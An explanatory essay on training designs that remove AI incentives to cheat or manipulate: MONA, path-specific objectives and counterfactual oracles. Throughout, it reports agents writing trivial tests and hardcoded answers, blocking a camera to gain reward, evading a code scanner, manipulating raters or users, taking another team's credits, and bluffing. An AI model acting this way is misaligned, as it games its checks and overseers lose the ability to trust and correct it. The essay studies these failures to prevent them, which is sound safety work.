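Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

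Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each of which reduces its reward by 5 points now and adds 1 point at each of the next ten steps. One is adding a set of useful tests. The other is an obscure change that makes it easier for the agent's work to pass. Without discounting, each is worth −5 + 10 = 5 under ordinary training, which therefore encourages both. Under MONA, an overseer might estimate the tests' later value at 8 and see no point in the obscure change. The agent would then receive −5 + 8 = 3 for the tests and −5 for the change. MONA therefore discourages the change even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as cheating, as long as the overseer sees no reason to favour it.

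An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan if its overseer approves each step. *MONA* proves that the agent can also do better than its overseer. If the approval equals the reward that a human expert could expect to earn from the next state onward, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, whereas an agent that imitates the expert can only match them.

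A second proof shows that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the reward that an optimal agent could expect. But if the reward has a loophole, that expected reward includes the gain from exploiting the loophole, so such approval would teach MONA's agent to exploit it too.

### What the theorem rules out

In the paper's diagram, each action affects the state of the world at that step, each state affects the next one, and rewards depend on the states. The paths from action *i* to its score are:

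- ordinary training: action *i* → state *i* → state *i*+1 → ... → state *j* → reward *j*, for every step *j* up to the end
- MONA: action *i* → state *i* → immediate reward *i*, and action *i* → state *i* → approval *i*

By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing action *i* has a control incentive on the current state, the current immediate reward and the current approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* to the end. The MONA agent's action still changes later states, but no arrow in its causal diagram leads from those states to anything that counts toward that action's score. The proof applies Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* to the paths in the two agents' causal diagrams.

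As with Theorem 18, "has" should strictly be "can have", but the negative half holds for any numbers, provided that approval does not depend on later states. Like the argument for decoupled approval, it applies to one action at a time, so an outer loop that selected agents by total reward would count later rewards again.

The agent can still gain by influencing the approver to see an action as useful, for instance by persuading a human rater that the results will be good. Asking the agent to explain each action gives the rater more information, but *MONA* warns that it can also make this kind of exploit more likely. The theorem does show that the agent has no incentive to influence the rater now in order to get higher ratings at later steps.

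### An agent that writes its own tests

Developers who can't fully check an agent's work may have to rely on checks that the agent helps write. To imitate this, the DeepMind researchers had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them.

A separate, frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers gave the test score a tenth of the weight of the code score. Under ordinary training, writing the tests therefore affects reward mainly by making the coding step easier or harder.

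Gemini could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They did ten training runs with each method. Both methods used the same rewards, but the code's score could affect adjustments to the test-writing step only in ordinary training, not in MONA.

Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but produced worse code, judged by tests the researchers had held back. Both methods improved the code over the first 300 to 400 training steps, though the ordinary agents were already writing narrower tests. By about step 500, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters,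 or 0.016 points, so the cheat earned slightly more reward than an honest solution. Ordinary agents later settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed value.

In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the paper's researchers, why MONA did not produce easy tests too. An easy test can be as correct as a hard one, and it is shorter. Lindner replied that the model had no initial tendency to write trivial tests and that MONA did not push it toward them. He also suspected that the scoring model gave higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions covered only correctness.

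The team did not try a score based purely on correctness. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the extra reward for weakening a test, but it doesn't show what would happen if weak tests were also the easiest for the model to write. Both methods produced some attempts at the two-step cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

MONA does not address cheating within the second step. The agent can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner said this happened occasionally, and more often under ordinary training. The researchers discouraged it with the penalty on long code.

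### A camera that the agent can block

To study longer tasks, the researchers used a small grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then get both into the hole and earn a point for each.

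The researchers based the approval on a policy that pushes in one box and stops. They calculated this policy's expected reward from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't increase that reward, so it earned no extra approval.

The researchers then varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps of reward that training counts before approval stands in for the rest. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the whole episode. With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera from starting positions where it could push in the second box soon afterwards. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera from every starting position. This fits the payoff rule for remaining steps, since blocking the camera increases the agent's reward only if the second box arrives while rewards still count.

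With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. The errors hardly changed the horizon at which it started to block the camera, so the range of safe horizons narrowed. Lindner recalled a safe range of roughly five to 15 steps in one case. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. The researchers could find these limits because they had planted the exploit and knew what to look for, but developers facing an unknown exploit would have to guess.

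Random errors are also a mild test. Lindner expects more trouble from an approver whose consistent bias happens to favour the first steps of an exploit. He thinks such biases are unlikely but considers the question open.

The team also trained neural networks on the grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the results that the team released:

| Training | Exploited the blocked camera | Pushed in one box as intended |
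|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath read these figures from the released data and did not repeat the full training runs, so they are not an independent replication.

The DeepMind researchers tested whether MONA avoided the exploit only because its agents rarely came across it. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA's agent unlearned this and learned to push in a single box, after about as much training as an untrained agent needed. This result is the clearest evidence that changing the incentive changed the behaviour, because limited exploration can't explain it.

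### Why there is no guarantee

A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more risk, but not always. *MONA* includes a small counterexample, in which an agent chooses between two paths of three steps:

| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which is worse overall. An agent that counts all three steps takes the upper path.

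The first step of an exploit may also happen to look good in the short term. The agent may then take that step for its own sake and need less foresight to complete the exploit. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits, but it prevented them from proving that a short horizon rules exploits out. Lindner said they found no set of assumptions they were happy with for such a proof.

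A long horizon doesn't guarantee that training will find an exploit either. In an experiment that the researchers left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had the higher spending limit in half of them. Agents trained on one auction at a time bid up to their limits. Agents trained on the whole series had an incentive to take turns winning at very low prices, and the researchers expected them to do so. These agents tried to cooperate, sometimes by signalling their limits through their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up.

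### Approval that depends on results

In another of the paper's tasks, multi-step reward hacking returned when the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval. The agent's action could again affect its approval, by changing the frozen model's behaviour and therefore the result. The agent could learn to steer the frozen model this way even though the frozen model could not learn to cooperate with it.

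*MONA* ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | What the agent can be rewarded for |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that would help the overseer |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Exploits that the forecasters foresee but don't flag |
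| The overseer finishes the task, and the result sets the approval | Nudging the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| An AI finishes the task in a simulator | Exploits that work in the simulator |
| An AI finishes the task in the real world | Anything that ordinary training rewards |

The first option is very restrictive because the agent gets no credit for a step that the overseer couldn't follow up on. The researchers expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in the test-writing experiment.

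Better forecasts can therefore make the method less safe. A trader in a prediction market who notices an exploit will bet that the agent earns a high reward, and has no reason to reveal the exploit. Filan argued that the danger comes from an approver who foresees the good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An approver who foresees neither has no reason to rate the exploit highly, and one who foresees both disapproves. For example, if an AI proposes setting up a company with a profit target, its overseer may correctly predict that the company will meet the target without being able to predict how.

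Lindner agreed the method could fail in this case, because the overseer's approval in effect already includes the final reward. He thought people would seldom predict the result well without also seeing how it would come about. Neither he nor Filan had data on this.

The researcher Richard Ngo raised an older objection, using the example of an AI that writes a book. A reader who approves of the first paragraph may be imagining a book that sells well, without realising that it would sell as effective propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a policy of long-term manipulation could be optimal under MONA, but replied that training is unlikely to arrive at this policy unless the model already plans that far ahead.

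Liang and colleagues take the opposite approach in *RLHS* (2025), showing raters simulated outcomes of an AI's advice before they rate it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback. Raters who see only the advice can reward it for sounding good, and MONA's raters have the same weakness.

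*MONA* replies that showing raters simulated outcomes helps against flattery, which is a single-step failure, but can encourage multi-step exploits. Both positions fit the evidence because the two groups measured different failures. Showing outcomes is riskier when the agent can do more to shape what the rater will see.

### An approver that learns from examples

The approval in the original grid came from a policy that already solved the task, and developers who had such a policy could just use it. Heath replaced that policy with approvers that learn from examples, which are closer to what developers would have.

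Heath's approver consists of two simple statistical models. One estimates the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it is part of the exploit. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way showed no reward hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent with ideal approval.

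These pilot runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, mostly with a single random seed, while the original neural-network agents trained for about a million steps. An agent that can barely push one box into the hole has little chance to cheat with two, so the absence of hacking may only reflect weak training, as Heath acknowledges. Longer runs might produce a competent agent or bring the exploit back.

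To estimate the probability of the exploit, the approver also needed examples that someone had already labelled as exploits, which MONA is meant to work without. Heath's pilots therefore don't test whether a learned approver can protect against an exploit that nobody has recognised.

### What the method gives up

MONA gives a step no credit for later benefits that no overseer can foresee. The paper *MONA* uses the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training on human approval would probably not have taught it to play that move.

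Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the loss. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some openings that programs discovered looked wrong to people at first, but often made sense about ten moves later, in a game of around 200 moves. A moderately longer horizon might therefore recover many such strategies. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement of each position as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would measure the lost skill but not the gain in safety, because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

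Lindner expects MONA to produce agents well above human level, because people can judge ideas that they could not have come up with. For example, he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would not have thought of it himself. The argument is plausible, but the experiments so far don't measure how much the method reduces performance on difficult work.

The loss in performance also depends on how long a step is. Lindner suggested that a research agent might work for an hour before a rater judges its approach, rather than for a day before a rater judges the result. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room to cheat. MONA doesn't address exploits that the agent can start and benefit from within one step. In an hour, for example, an office agent could edit its checker or take another team's credits, and benefit before the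 rating.

Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. *MONA* adds that people must be able to evaluate a whole step accurately. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more judgements, and Lindner expects the extra judgements to cost more than the method saves in computation. He noted that ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA because raters usually judge one response at a time. The extra cost arises when developers train agents on long tasks.

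In 2025 the DeepMind researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector. For example, an agent might learn to compress the malicious code it sends so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward unless doing so also looked useful to the overseer.

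*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, and that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour. These findings weaken the case for waiting, but the report doesn't show how much of the cheating depends on earlier steps that prepare for later ones, which is the only kind MONA addresses.

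The DeepMind team had hoped to test the method in more realistic settings, but the language models it started with were too weak to learn from long tasks. Lindner said nobody would build a coding agent the way the team did in the test-writing experiment. He expected realistic tests to be much easier with newer models, which already act sensibly on a computer before this kind of training begins.

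## Leaving chosen causal routes out of the score

*MONA* drops all later results from a step's score and relies on an overseer to add back some of their value. A more selective design counts later rewards, except for whatever the agent would gain by changing certain variables. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective because it credits an action only for effects that follow permitted causal paths.

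Developers first divide the state of the world into ordinary variables, which the agent may use as means to a higher score, and "delicate" ones, which it may not. A variable is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. For example, a user's political beliefs are delicate because few developers would want to specify which beliefs their recommender should encourage, and a system that benefits from changing those beliefs could do damage.

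Sometimes developers know what they want from a variable but still can't reward the agent for achieving it. If the variable is the stored reward rule, a penalty for changing it may stop working once the agent has changed it. If it is the market price of an asset, deliberately influencing it may be illegal. Developers may also want a division of labour, similar to how judges are expected to apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

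### Scoring an action against a default

Write *Z* for the delicate variables, *a* for the action under consideration and *ā* for a default action, such as showing a harmless post. The score for *a* is then

total reward if the agent does *a*, but *Z* develops as it would have after *ā*

The calculation also needs a policy for the agent's later actions, so it uses the one the agent currently expects to follow. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this total minus the reward from the default action, but that reward is the same for every *a*, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

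This is the nested counterfactual from the test for a control incentive, but here it replaces the real score instead of being compared with it.

In the general diagram, the action and both parts of the state can affect both parts of the next state. The diagram that the agent trains on lacks two kinds of arrow, at the present step and at every later one:

- action → next delicate state
- ordinary state → next delicate state

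The second kind of arrow must also be removed, because otherwise the agent could change a delicate variable through an ordinary one. With both kinds removed, no directed path leads from the action to *Z*, so by Theorem 18 there is no control incentive on *Z*. Arrows out of *Z* remain, so the agent can still respond to the delicate variables. In the real world all the arrows remain, and the agent's actions may still change *Z*.

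### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into a river. The rewards are:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
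| Push | 0, and the person falls in | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the person's position is delicate, and the default is that it stays as it is, the agent calculates as if the person were still on the path after a push. Pushing and then taking the short way earns nothing in that calculation, so the agent takes the long way, which earns 1.

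If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the calculation starts with the person in the river, and the agent takes the short way for a score of 10. To show this, the researchers gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally pushed the person by accident and then used the open path. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for each push, the ordinary agent gets −1, while the changed agent gets 1 without random actions and averages 0.9 with them. It would have averaged less if it had still taken the long way after an accident.

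The agent can benefit from its own accident because the calculation starts again at each decision, but it can't gain by planning one. Accident-prone agents still collect more ordinary reward on average than careful ones, so an outer loop that ranked agents by ordinary reward would favour the accident-prone ones.

Developers could simply penalise pushing in this small world. The method is meant for cases where they can't specify what to penalise, such as those involving political beliefs.

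### Three ways to set the default

Someone has to estimate how the delicate variables would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

| Default | What developers work out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | How *Z* would develop if a harmless policy chose the actions | A good simulation of the whole system |
| Drift rule | How *Z* usually changes from one step to the next | Knowledge of its natural course |
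| Frozen value | Nothing beyond the value of *Z* at the start | Little natural change |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. The difference matters when a variable changes for outside reasons. Suppose an election campaign raises a reader's chance of clicking on political news from 0.3 to 0.5, whatever the recommender shows. With a frozen value, the recommender would still plan as if the chance were 0.3. A drift rule would work if the developers had foreseen the campaign's effect, and a trusted policy would work if their simulation included it.

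Whichever they choose, the default must not depend on anything the action affects, because that would restore the path through *Z*. It also shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

### Why experiments don't settle the score

Developers can measure the path-specific score for effects over a single step by trying the action and the default on many users. This usually doesn't work for effects over several steps, because some ordinary variables affect the reward both along a permitted path and through *Z*. The formula requires such a variable to have its real value on the permitted path and its default value on the path through *Z*, and developers can't observe both in a single run.

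Suppose post A leaves half of users cheerful, and so does the default post B. A user's opinion of a product follows her mood, and she later clicks on an advertisement if her mood and opinion match, but not otherwise. The path-specific score for post A combines her mood after A with the opinion she would have formed after B. If the two posts cheer up the same people, mood and opinion match for everyone and the score is 1. If each post cheers up exactly the people whom the other leaves gloomy, the score is 0. In an experiment that shows A to some users and B to others, half of each group would be cheerful either way, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases, however many users take part.

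Developers can avoid this problem in a simulation by running both posts on the same user with the same random inputs. For real users, they need extra assumptions. Carey points to 2022 work in which Carroll and colleagues infer a user's hidden preferences from gradual changes in behaviour over a long series of interactions.

### The recommender under a changed score

In their rerun of the simulated news service, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a service may reasonably win loyalty by being good. The recommenders still learned from users' responses at every step, but when ranking them, the outer loop now scored each one as if preferences had followed a default.

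The experiments used all three defaults. The frozen default kept users' preferences as they were at the start. The drift rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step. The trusted policy recommended articles at random, and a simulation computed what users would have come to like as a result.

Each version reduced the drift in preferences compared with the ordinary outer loop, and the trusted policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These results suggest that the method is selective and adds little training time, at least where a simulator can supply the default.

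Preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations, but they drifted less. The decrease is evidence that the control incentive had caused some of the drift. The remaining drift came from influence that no longer raised the score.

### Influence that serves no purpose

Carey's impact incentive covers such influence by comparing the agent's optimal policies with a baseline policy. There is an impact incentive on a variable *W* if, under every optimal policy, *W* can differ from its value under the baseline by more than a chosen threshold.

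A causal diagram allows an impact incentive on *W* exactly when one directed path leads from the decision to *W* and another leads from the decision to the score. A control incentive requires a single directed path from the decision through *W* to the score. A path-specific objective removes that path but can leave separate paths to *W* and to the score, so an impact incentive may remain.

For example, suppose a recommender chooses between an article on politics and one on gardening. Given the user's original tastes, the chance of a click is 0.6 for politics and 0.5 for gardening. The politics article also shifts the user's opinions by 0.2 on some scale, while the gardening article doesn't change them. If the recommender maximises clicks as predicted from the original tastes, it shows the politics article. It has no control incentive on the user's opinions, because they don't enter its score.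 But relative to a baseline of showing the gardening article, it has an impact incentive on them at any threshold below 0.2.

Scoring an agent by a person's present wishes can even require the agent to change those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In its version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises reward as judged by his present wishes will urge him to write poetry and keep writing it, and he will come to wish for a different life. Judging by the wishes he would have had without the assistant doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

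Developers who want to limit influence itself can subtract from the score a penalty for the distance between *W* and its baseline value. In the example above, a penalty equal to that distance lowers the score for politics from 0.6 to 0.4, and the recommender switches to gardening. The penalty also adds a causal arrow from opinions to the score, which gives the recommender a control incentive to keep opinions near the baseline.

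Carey thinks a path-specific objective suits the worry that the recommender will manipulate people, because it removes the incentive to do so and leaves users free to discover new interests. A penalty is more appropriate if the worry is that other people's posts are pushing users toward extremism, since developers may then want the recommender to actively resist the change. A penalty can also be easier to measure if it compares how opinions are distributed under the two policies, instead of comparing two versions of the same user, because ordinary experiments can supply both distributions.

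Without such a penalty, the method's safety depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A variable is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a website that requires people to type a command before it deletes their code, which makes accidental deletion unlikely but doesn't stop deliberate deletion. A path-specific objective suits variables that are unlikely to be harmed by accident and are in danger only from deliberate interference.

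A single bad case shows that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward program that developers can isolate from the rest of the system. They suggest the same for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But they add that this second assumption could fail if the content that most interests a person, given what they already believe, happens to be the content that radicalises them.

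### When another variable stands in

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise an objection that goes beyond side effects, arguing that an agent can still act as if it were manipulating a variable after its designers have removed it from the score. They are objecting to Carey and colleagues' recommender, which predicts clicks from users' original opinions.

They give the example of a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell weapons. A longsword and a much more expensive, flashy sword are equally good, and the player initially knows this. After losing to a stronger opponent who carries the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys it. To prevent this, the designers have the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. The two possible opponents teach the player the same thing about fighting with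 a sword, so the matches differ only in their effect on the ranking. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the stronger opponent.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which takes different skills. The player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to use one:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill learned | Player's ranking | Purchase |
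|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equally good | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equally good | Never observed |

The changed score depends on the last row. The data are equally consistent with a model in which the ranking determines the purchase and one in which the skill does. If the ranking determines it, the missing entry is the longsword and the remedy works. If the skill does, the missing entry is the mace, and the system matches new players with mace-wielders exactly as before.

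A large dataset might contain a few players who learned the mace and kept their original ranking, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine, for example, an artist who never notices how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its plans for every player on that artist.

Researchers who developed the diagrams agreed in the comments that a variable without a control incentive may still change as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the term to make the distinction clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than that, because the agent's choices can look just like deliberate manipulation. He seems right. The theorem holds for the score the designers defined, but the agent maximises an estimate of it, and in the mace example that estimate can include the player's ranking again through a proxy.

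Another commenter suggested treating the player's skill as delicate too. This closes the gap, and designers could do the same for any other stand-in they find, but each addition leaves the system with fewer ways to do its job. The commenter noted that if designers went far enough, they might as well pick opponents at random.

The same commenter described a case where the method does work. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the visit ends when the user declines one. The user accepts each cat post with probability 0.5. They accept the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they accept all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, against 0.97 for five cat posts. With the user's opinion of pandas held at its initial level, the expected total for pandas is only 0.66, so the system shows cats. This results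 in about one fewer expected click per visit but avoids making users fonder of pandas.

### Older remedies as special cases

Several designs from earlier work turn out to be path-specific objectives with particular choices of delicate variable and default:

| Design | Delicate part | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Judging plans by the present reward rule | Reward rule | Frozen value |
| Predicting the rule a user would have installed under a harmless policy | Reward rule | Trusted policy |
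| Decoupled approval | Feedback mechanism | A second action from the agent's own policy |
| Predicting clicks from original tastes | User's tastes | Frozen value |
| Context swapping | The learner's surroundings | A copy that other learners have shaped |

These designs share an assumption that, according to Farquhar and colleagues, earlier work had not acknowledged. Each design removes a reason to interfere with something, so each is safe only if that thing is stable. A frozen reward rule gives an agent no reason to rewrite the rule, but it won't help if the agent's ordinary work tends to overwrite the file that holds it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that ignores the squares for the stored values may still step on one if it lies on the shortest route.

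### Losing good influence with the bad

Cutting a path removes every use of it, including the legitimate ones. If developers had treated the team's credits as delicate in the office task with the cloud budget, GLM-5.1 would have gained nothing by taking 500 credits from another team. But it would also have gained nothing by requesting an extension, which the policy allowed, because an extension also helps only by changing the number of credits. Removing only the incentive to take credits would require separate variables in the diagram for approved and unapproved credits.

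*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests the method on two small games. In the first, a defender is strong 90% of the time, and an attacker who can't see its strength watches whether it defends or retreats. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak defender means retreating. A weak defender that bluffs by defending gets 2, while one that honestly retreats is attacked and gets 1, so ordinary training produces the bluff. When the researchers removed the causal link from the defender's choice to the attacker's, the defender could control only the 1 for suitable behaviour, and it learned to be honest.

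In the second game, one agent knows a number and earns points only through the other player's guess. Occasionally it earns more if the guess is wrong. Leaving the route through the guess out of its score prevented deception but also removed the agent's only way to earn points, so it learned nothing. The same change would stop an agent from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate.

Sahbane and colleagues' alternative, called shielding, leaves the path in place and rejects any policy that meets a formal definition of deception. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it checked every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small, and it needed a safe policy to start from. Shielding also needs a definition of the bad influence, and developers usually turn to path-specific objectives because they don't have such a definition.

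When the delicate variable is a person's preferences, choosing the default is a moral choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when he begins using a therapy chatbot. If his preferences are frozen at that point, a chatbot that maximises reward according to them may encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them later. Letting his preferences follow their natural course avoids this failure, but gives the chatbot no credit for helping him improve on that course, even though such help is why people see therapists.

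Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question the idea that people have settled preferences for an AI system to satisfy or leave alone. They collect evidence that what people want shifts with age, hunger, the choices they have just made and the wording of the question. If asking about preferences changes them, developers can't just record a starting value and freeze it. Kanwal and Tran also note that schools and public health services deliberately shape some preferences, such as those about fairness or smoking. They want developers to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and then govern that influence.

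*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tries to avoid that decision by accepting a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction when judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. A policy that meets this requirement may still change what the person wants. The requirement is so strict that in some of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets it is to do nothing.

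## Scoring predictions only when nobody reads them

A path-specific objective requires an estimate of what would have happened under a default action. When a system only makes forecasts, developers can sometimes observe that outcome directly by withholding a forecast from everyone who might act on it and waiting to see what happens.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a system forecasts demand for a product and scores better the smaller its squared error. If nobody reads the forecast, demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. The same is true if the system announces 100. But if it announces 160, suppliers add capacity and sign contracts with buyers for that amount, and demand averages 160 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 20² = 400 if the system announces 100 and 2² = 4 if it announces 160.

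The causal path runs from the forecast to its readers, then to demand, then to the score. If the forecast stays at 160 but demand is set to what it would have been after an announcement of 100, the expected error rises from 4 to 60² + 20² = 4,000, so the system has a control incentive on demand. Limiting its score to one episode doesn't remove this incentive, because the system gains on the forecast it is making now, whereas a learner that shifts its training data gains only on later predictions.

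Once announced, 100 and 160 are both correct on average, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, using the example of a stock market that trusts its forecaster. A forecast of rising prices makes people buy, and a forecast of falling prices makes them sell, so either can come true. Scoring the system on accuracy rewards it for forecasting whichever outcome is easier to predict, even if another outcome would be better for people.

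### Hiding a few answers at random

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw hides the answer with some small probability.
2. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
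3. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward for accuracy comes from a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects the best score by reporting its true belief. Squared error works this way. For the demand forecast, the expected errors are:

| Forecast | If people read it | If nobody reads it |
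|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 160 | 4 | 4,000 |

An ordinary forecaster is scored on the middle column, so it does best by answering 160. The counterfactual oracle is scored only on the last column. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle's expected score is −4 for answering 100 and −40 for answering 160.

The forecast cannot affect its score by influencing readers. When the draw hides the answer, the forecast affects the score directly, but nobody reads it. When people read the answer, the forecast affects demand through them, but the reward is already fixed.

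A single diagram of both cases would still show that path, because each arrow in the path exists in one case or the other. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Everitt and colleagues instead use a twin diagram, which keeps the two versions of the world separate.

The argument also requires that the oracle can't influence the random draw or the automatic scorer. With squared error, the oracle is penalized only when its answer is hidden, and it usually is penalized then, so an oracle that could tamper with the draw would lower its penalty by preventing hidden cases. A commenter in the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objects that the design just moves the difficulty to the scorer, which has to withstand a very capable system while nobody looks at the answers.

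### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens next.

Limiting the oracle to a list of allowed answers prevents it from writing a long message that persuades its operators to release it, but it can still influence the outcome through the people who read its answer. If the list for the demand question is 80, 100 and 160, and only 160 sets off the rush of contracts, the oracle still scores best by answering 160. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave no answer. This design works worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

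In return, the oracle can help with questions that people can settle only by acting on the answer. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most likely to succeed, then fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its choice turned out than the random project.

Combining several such oracles can undo the protection. Suppose developers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they can't score the first half before reading the second, each oracle may gain by sending half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could also send a dangerous message in parts if its reward covers several answers.

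### What hidden answers cost

The counterfactual oracle learns slowly. If the draw hides 1% of answers, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scored cases, and people read the other 9,900 answers even while the oracle answers poorly. Commenters in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggest training it on past data first and skipping the zero rewards, because those rewards might confuse learning. Hiding some answers would still be useful after this training, because conditions change and a random draw keeps the scored questions similar to the ones people rely on.

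The forecasts also predict only what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Hidden forecasts had no effect on profits, but publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

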